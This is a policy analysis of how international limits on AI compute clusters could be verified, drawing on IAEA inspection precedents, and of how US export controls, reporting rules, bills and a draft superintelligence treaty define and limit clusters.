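The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, has long used seals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that nuclear facilities have more than 23,000 of them. During visits, inspectors check the seals for signs that someone has moved or used the material behind them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls this the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA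 Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI. The comparison is closest for chips that are switched off or in storage, because a seal on a busy server may have to come off whenever a part fails, while one on a container of nuclear material may stay closed for years.

The closest precedent for a moved cable comes from uranium enrichment. An enrichment plant passes uranium gas through groups of centrifuges called cascades, and the pipes between the cascades affect how highly it can enrich the uranium. In January 2023, during an unannounced inspection of Iran's underground plant at Fordow, IAEA inspectors found that Iran had, without first telling the agency, connected two cascades in a way that differed substantially from its declaration. Counting the centrifuges would not have revealed the change.

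The Fordow case shows that inspectors can detect altered connections during an unannounced visit. But it also shows that an operator can make such changes while inspections are under way, and changes to pipes are easier to see than changes to a network switch's settings. Cameras stay in place only as long as the host country allows. Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras from its nuclear sites in June 2022, though the removal was obvious, so other governments knew they had lost information.

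### What inspectors might learn

Verifiers want to see as much as possible, but operators may fear that inspectors will learn more than they need to. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that this risk is lower at data centres than at weapons sites. An inspector walking through a hall would see the layout, equipment and connections they are there to check, but would be very unlikely to learn anything about the models or data. Nuclear inspections have also limited what inspectors can see, for example by covering parts of an object or measuring only its outside. AI inspections would need their own versions of these limits.

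Opening servers would be more sensitive, particularly where the operator designs its own chips and circuit boards. Some sensors could also reveal sensitive information. *Verification for International AI Governance* cites evidence that someone who measures a GPU's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from it, even when the chip encrypts its work. Power accounting needs only averages over much longer periods, which do not carry the same risk. Precisely timed recordings of sound or radio signals could reveal the location of a secret facility, so a verifier would have to restrict access to them.

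A government that considers its chips important to its armed forces may want to keep their locations secret from a rival. It may also suspect that the rival will use challenge inspections to get into sites unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres at military sites, as does *Verification for International AI Governance*. If some chips have to be at military sites, the draft agreement on superintelligence would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This would protect secrets, but the verifier would depend more on cameras and seals and have fewer inspectors to confirm that this equipment was working.

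### Sites that nobody has declared

Inspections of declared buildings cannot find a hidden one. At the per-chip speed Meta achieved with Llama, about 7,900 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. These chips would need only about 10 MW, based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate of power use. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that around 500 data centres worldwide had more power capacity than that in 2023. Satellite images can show a data centre's construction and heat, but probably not whether it contains AI chips. Some military reactors produce more than enough electricity for a site of this size, so a hidden site might not appear even in power grid records.

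Newer chips make secret buildings harder to find. Three racks of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs would fit in an ordinary room and could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, by the earlier estimate for four-bit training, which probably overstates their speed. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards, because only a few companies can make them, and searching for secret buildings as a supplement.

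The tracking would have to be very thorough. If a country owned a million H100s and the verifier had located 99 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that each chip a verifier accounts for reduces the possible scale of a secret project, as long as nobody is making chips in secret. The oldest chips may be the hardest to find, since many changed hands before any tracking began.

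Arms control offers some precedents for searching beyond declared sites, such as the treaty banning nuclear tests, which provides for on-site inspections covering up to 1,000 square kilometres. But a nuclear explosion sends out shock waves that help inspectors decide where to look, and a small data centre gives no comparable signal. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Iran's undeclared facilities among the limits of nuclear verification. Fordow was one until 2009, when Iran acknowledged the plant shortly before Western leaders revealed what their intelligence agencies knew. The inspectors who found the altered pipes in 2023 were there only because the plant was no longer secret. A cluster limit would likewise depend on both inspections at known sites and intelligence about unknown ones.

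### When a state leaves the agreement

A state can also openly stop cooperating. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, so other governments had more than three years to respond.

A state that abandoned a cluster limit could move much faster. With full-speed links restored, 1,000 GB200 racks could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight days, so the time it takes to restore the links could matter more than the length of the training run. Flipping a switch takes almost no time, but obtaining and installing thousands of fast cables and network switches might take weeks or months, which would give other governments more time to react. An agreement could create this delay by requiring operators to store their fast equipment in another country, although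 this would be hard to combine with frequent fast periods.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. A similar rule for AI would give other governments useful warning only if inspections continued and the caps stayed in place until the notice expired. No inspection system can force a state to respect such a rule, but inspectors who are refused entry can report it the same day. Other governments would then know they could no longer rely on the declared layout.

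## How laws and draft treaties define and limit a cluster

Inspectors can check whether a building complies with a rule only if the rule defines a single cluster. Two rows of servers in the same hall might be one cluster or two, depending on the cable between them, so lawmakers need a test based on speed, distance, shared work or something else. Lawmakers have written several such tests since 2022, mostly for export controls and reporting duties. No known law now in force requires an inter-pod cap.

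US export controls limit what companies may sell abroad. Since November 2026 they also cover chips for data centres that provide a lot of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A 2023 executive order required the owners of large clusters to report them but did not limit their size, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A draft treaty and a bill in Congress would ban some AI development, but neither has become law. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53, signed in 2025, uses 10²⁶. Both thresholds measure how much computation went into a model, and neither law restricts how an operator connects its chips.

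### Export controls on linked computers

Entry 4A003 of the US export control list covers certain computers and related equipment. Paragraph g applies to equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external links, if each link can carry more than 2 GB/s in one direction. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls, use very similar wording. An exporter may need a licence to sell such equipment to some destinations.

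The 4A003 threshold of 16 Gb/s is 16,000 times Scher and Thiergart's cap, and a single 400 Gb/s port on an AI server runs at 25 times that threshold. The paragraph excludes passive equipment, links inside a machine and ordinary network interfaces. BIS does not classify routers and switches as computers either, so the control does not cover most of the equipment an operator would use to join two pods. It also regulates only the sale, so it does not limit how many links the buyer installs once the equipment has arrived lawfully.

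The definition of a "supercomputer" comes closer to describing a cluster. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it in October 2022 and answered questions about it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A supercomputer is a computing system that could perform at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres), which is enough space for 400 racks of the size BIS uses as its example. Exporters need a licence if they know that an item will help build or run such a machine in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

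By NVIDIA's highest rating for 64-bit arithmetic, about 1,500 H100s, or twelve pods of 128, reach the threshold. The definition gives no link speed, so it is unclear whether twelve pods joined by 1 Mb/s links would count as one system. When a company asked what "closely coupled" processors meant in a note, BIS replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of processors working in parallel in one location over a fast network, but that the note adds no requirement to the main definition. BIS did exclude computers joined over the internet across long distances. Its reply does not settle whether computers in two cities joined by a private fibre line would count, since they are neither in one location nor connected over the internet.

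Because of the volume test, an operator that spread its racks through a larger hall might fall outside the definition even if the links were just as fast. The definition also counts 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, while AI developers now train mostly in 16 bits or fewer. BIS asked the public whether ordinary commercial data centres might increasingly meet the definition, and how to exclude them.

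Another commenter pointed out that an installation could be below the threshold on the day of the sale, and its operator could quietly add chips from another supplier later. Any cluster limit has this problem. BIS answered that an exporter's duty depends on what the exporter knows, and that it did not expect exporters to collect signed statements from every computer user in China. BIS also said it would keep adding supercomputer operators to its list of restricted companies. A duty based on the exporter's knowledge may be reasonable for a rule about sales, but compliance with a cluster limit depends on how the operator wires its chips for years after the sale.

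### The chips built to fit under 600 GB/s

In October 2022, BIS also restricted exports of individual AI chips to China, requiring a licence only for chips that met both of two conditions. The first concerned bandwidth. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* gives the threshold as 600 GB/s over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, counting both directions, which corresponds to 300 GB/s each way. The second was a computing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

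The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of NVIDIA's A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and has links to other GPUs that carry 600 GB/s. In late 2022, NVIDIA began offering Chinese customers the A800, which was equally fast at AI arithmetic but had links of 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, with links of 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900 GB/s. The slower links let NVIDIA sell both chips without a licence, even though the H800 was about three times as fast at AI arithmetic as the restricted A100.

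DeepSeek then trained a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, on 2,048 H800s. According to its December 2024 technical report, the model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.79 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days. These figures imply roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit in the 2025 draft treaty.

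DeepSeek's engineers designed the training around the slower links. They avoided tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest connections, and sent each token to experts on no more than four servers. They also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit, which required 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units to handle communication. Nobody has published the same run on H100s, so it is unknown how much the slower links still hampered training, but they didn't prevent DeepSeek from producing one of the strongest open models of its time.

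This does not show that inter-pod caps fail, because the export threshold led NVIDIA to slow the links inside a server, and by a factor of only 2.25. The network between servers kept its normal speed. An inter-pod cap instead slows the network between pods and leaves the links inside a server alone. The table compares the bandwidth per GPU in one direction.

| | Inside a server | Between servers in a pod | Between pods |
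|---|---|---|---|
| H100s with no limit | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| DeepSeek's H800s | 200 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| H100s in pods of 128 with a 1 Mb/s cap | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s | about 1 KB/s |

DeepSeek's GPUs had about 50 million times as much bandwidth between servers as each chip would get under Scher and Thiergart's cap. DeepSeek's methods for coping with a link with half the bandwidth are therefore weak evidence of how well developers could cope with a limit that strict.

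DeepSeek-V3 illustrates a different weakness of capping communication between pods. Its 2,048 chips would make only 16 pods of 128, and one pod could have done the whole training alone, so no such cap could have slowed the run more than 16-fold. A pod of H800s has about 10 TB of fast memory, enough for the training state at 8 bytes per weight. At DeepSeek's efficiency, it could have finished the training in about two and a half years.

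### Why BIS dropped the threshold

BIS removed the bandwidth condition in October 2023, about a year after introducing it. In its summary of the change, BIS cites public comments, recent technical developments and its own analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. BIS explains more specifically in the rule that it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 control could train AI models nearly as well as those the control covered.

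In one reply in the rule's introduction, BIS says it "retains" the transfer-rate parameter, which contradicts the summary. The control's new wording resolves the conflict because it depends only on computing performance. It now covers any chip with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800 or more, however slow its links. TPP is essentially the 2022 computing score with a clearer method of calculation. The A800 and H800 both exceed the threshold, so removing the bandwidth condition was enough to bring them under the control.

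BIS added a second test, performance density, to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density is at least 5.92. The A100's density is about 6.0, so a smaller chip with the same density would also be covered if it met the TPP minimum.

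These tests do not define a cluster. A chip has the same classification whether the buyer wants ten or 100,000, and whether or not the buyer plans to connect them.

Bandwidth has since returned to export policy in other forms. In April 2025, NVIDIA told investors that the US government now required a licence to export to China its H20 chip or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

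In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rules again. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports to China for chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse these exports. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth, but the exporter must report the chip's figure and an independent American laboratory must check it, usually on a sample from each shipment. The H200's links carry 900 GB/s, one and a half times the 2022 threshold.

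The January rule gives regulators a legal definition of interconnect bandwidth and a way to test it. The definition covers traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections, except those to other chips in the same package. A future rule could limit bandwidth without inventing a new measure. However, a laboratory in the United States tests the chips before export, so its results cannot show which cables and switches the buyer will attach.

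### What page 73486 asks

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite page 73486 of the October 2023 rule as a source on low-throughput cables, but that page does not mention cables or require any link to be slowed. It contains questions to the public, including the one about sets of up to 256 accelerators with a limit of 1 GB/s, a precursor to the fixed set.

BIS wanted designs that would be hard to circumvent, and it asked how much they would cost, how long they would take and whether anyone would buy the chips. Manufacturers that ignored the question would have remained under the ordinary licence rules. The January 2026 rule eased exports of the H200 without requiring any such limit.

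The page is therefore good evidence that a regulator took limits on groups of chips seriously, but it is not a precedent for requiring operators to install slow cables.

### Clusters that owners had to report

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gave the first widely used legal definition of an AI cluster. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the government where the cluster was and how much computing power it had. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, a cluster had to report if it met all of these conditions:

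- its machines were in a single data centre;
- networking of over 100 Gb/s connected them "transitively";
- together they could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

"Transitively" means that machines count as connected if a chain of fast links joins them, even if no cable runs directly between them. Without this word, an operator could have argued that a large network was only a collection of connected pairs.

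The order did not specify the numerical precision of the operations. By NVIDIA's ratings without sparsity, reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, 50,000 H100s in 8-bit, or 2,900 Rubin GPUs in 4-bit. The definition would therefore have covered far smaller groups of chips with each generation. That is appropriate for a reporting rule if smaller groups become more capable.

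This definition treats groups of chips joined by slow links as separate clusters. An operator with 100,000 H100s in pods of 128, with capped links between pods, would have had about 780 small clusters and nothing to report. That is consistent with the case for inter-pod caps. But groups joined by links far faster than any proposed cap would also have counted as separate clusters. Two groups of 30,000 H100s connected at 90 Gb/s would each have been below the threshold in eight-bit arithmetic, although together they exceeded it. Sending a gradient for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B over that link takes 72 seconds. If each training step took 20 seconds and the groups exchanged gradients every 100 steps, the exchanges would lengthen the run by less than 4 per cent.

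Google's run across four regions and Covenant-72B both used links much slower than the order's minimum link speed, so the order would have treated the machines at either end as unconnected. Both runs also spanned several sites, so the single-data-centre condition would have separated the groups anyway. This might have mattered less for the largest companies, because each of their sites could pass the threshold by itself.

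In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but excluded sparsity from the count. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre and raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 Gb/s. The rule could therefore have covered clusters spread over several sites, but it would have missed those with links between 100 and 300 Gb/s. BIS had not adopted it when President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

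California's legislature used nearly the same definition in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large models, but set the link speed at 100 Gb/s and did not require the machines to be in a single data centre. The bill would have required a cluster's operator to identify any customer who wanted enough computing power to train a very large model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. It would not have limited the size of a cluster. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

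### Export rules in 2026

The US government came closer to restricting clusters abroad in a draft export rule in early 2026. News outlets described the draft on 5 March, according to Fudan University. It would have divided buyers into tiers by how much computing power they wanted, with the lowest tier covering fewer than 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs or their equivalent. Even these buyers could have needed a licence, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters. An exemption would have required the exporter to monitor the chips and the buyer to use software that prevented them from being linked to other chips to form a "cluster".

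This resembles the bargain BIS had explored in 2023, with lighter licensing in exchange for a technical limit on how chips work together. How strict the condition was would have depended on the definition of "cluster". The GPUs in a server or rack are already linked, so a ban on all links would have made the chips almost useless. If the software had let all of a buyer's 1,000 chips work together and blocked only links to outside chips, the buyer could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months, by the earlier estimate for GB200 racks. The condition also relied on software running on the buyer's machines, which is easier to alter than a cable or a sealed switch.

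The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, before it took effect, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. An official described the draft and the discussions around it as preliminary.

A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November 2026 took effect, and it covers groups of data centres. It addresses a gap that a commenter had pointed out after the first chip controls: Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they could not import. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get round existing restrictions.

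According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence under the rule if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The 12 million TPP threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 300 GPUs in GB200 racks. It applies to a single data centre or to the combined total of several "linked data centers", which are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

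This test depends on how sites work together and sets no minimum link speed. An operator could not avoid the threshold by dividing its Chinese customers' chips between two closely integrated sites. Using slow links probably would not help either, because sites that share out users' requests and keep copies of the same data might count as linked even if the line between them was far too slow for training. That is sensible for a rule about access to computing power, because 760 H100s are useful for inference wherever they are. It would be a poor definition for a cluster limit, because separating its pods would not help an operator comply.

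The November rule also handles later changes better than the supercomputer definition does. It covers transfers within a country and changes of use after the original export, including those made by someone who took no part in the first sale. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. But the rule restricts only who may use a cluster, so it does not limit the size or wiring of a data centre that serves other customers.

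The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system.

### Proposed bans

The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, by Scher and others, has the broadest definition. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, if the chips are in the same place, if they have more than 25 Gb/s of total bandwidth between separate servers, or if their operator has networked them to perform work together.

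Countries that joined would have to move all covered clusters to declared facilities and allow an international body to monitor them. That body could use inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and could demand challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under supervision. The threshold is low because of these limits. Sixteen H100s running at the speed Meta achieved would need 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴.

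An operator could not escape this definition by using slow links, because chips in one building count together however they are connected, and a pod of 128 H100s alone has eight times the threshold capacity. Even a single server with eight Blackwell GPUs exceeds the threshold. The treaty would therefore apply to many universities and small companies, and its verifiers would have to monitor much more than under a rule for large clusters. An inter-pod cap could still help verifiers decide which pods to check first, but the treaty's definition does not require one.

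*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, would ban AI systems based on what they can do. Their summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had established rules and a process for reviewing models.

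A definition based on abilities does not become outdated as chips and algorithms improve. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained, and such a definition gives an inspector nothing to look for in a data hall. A regulator enforcing the pause would need some physical sign of forbidden training, and limits on clusters could be one option.

### What each definition misses

| Text | Status and effect | Test | If an operator joins several sites | If links between pods are slow |
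|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment entry 4A003.g | in force; limits exports | a link above 2 GB/s | applies at any distance | the slow links are exempt |
| "Supercomputer" definition | in force; limits exports | 100 petaflops (64-bit) or 200 (32-bit) in 41,600 cubic feet | excludes sites joined over the internet; private lines unclear | unclear |
| Chip rule, 2022 | replaced in 2023; limited exports | 600 GB/s per chip, plus computing speed | no test for a cluster | no test for a cluster |
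| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | revoked; required reports | 10²⁰ operations per second, over 100 Gb/s, one data centre | each site counts separately | each pod counts separately |
| BIS reporting rule, 2024 | proposal only | 10²⁰ operations per second, over 300 Gb/s | could count as one | each pod counts separately |
| SB 1047, 2024 | vetoed; would have required checks on customers | 10²⁰ operations per second, over 100 Gb/s | could count as one | each pod counts separately |
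| Draft export rule, March 2026 | withdrawn; would have limited linking | software that prevents a "cluster" | depends on the meaning of "cluster" | depends on the meaning of "cluster" |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | in force; limits exports by end use | 12 million TPP for certain customers | linked sites count as one | may still count as one |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | proposal; would limit training | capacity of 16 H100s, plus one of three tests | counts as one if the sites work together | each pod of 128 is still covered |
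| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | bill; would ban systems | a system's abilities | no cluster test in the sponsors' definition | no cluster test in the sponsors' definition |

The reporting rules used a link speed of 100 Gb/s to decide which machines belonged together. An inter-pod cap needs a much lower figure, such as 1 Mb/s, and has to apply to everything that leaves the pod. These figures differ by a factor of 100,000, and the published low-communication training runs between distant groups of chips used speeds between the two. If a government copied the executive order's definition into a law that limited clusters, operators could comply and still train large models across several groups of chips.

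Lawmakers could base part of a stricter rule on existing texts. The draft treaty adds up all the bandwidth between servers, so an operator could not comply by using many links that were each slow enough. The November 2026 rule covers changes made after a sale. A new rule would also need to state the period over which inspectors average the traffic. Under a limit of 1 Mb/s, a pod could send 10.8 GB in one burst if traffic were averaged over a day, or 324 GB if it were averaged over a month. A model with about 650 billion weights, stored at four bits each, would fit in the larger burst.

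The maximum size of a pod is harder to specify. A limit of 128 chips weakens as chips improve. A limit on combined TPP might avoid this, but one based on the 2024 example of 128 H100s would be about 2 million, and a single GB200 rack has about 2.9 million. Operators commonly use that rack to serve large models, so lawmakers would have to either raise the limit or require the racks to be split.

Any such figure would need regular revision, which a national regulator can do quickly. BIS discarded its bandwidth threshold after a year, and its November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. A treaty normally changes only when its members agree, which can take longer. To avoid that delay, the draft treaty would let the head of its technical body immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would be dangerous, subject to later approval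 by member states. Governments would have to trust that official, because a change could make their existing data centres illegal.
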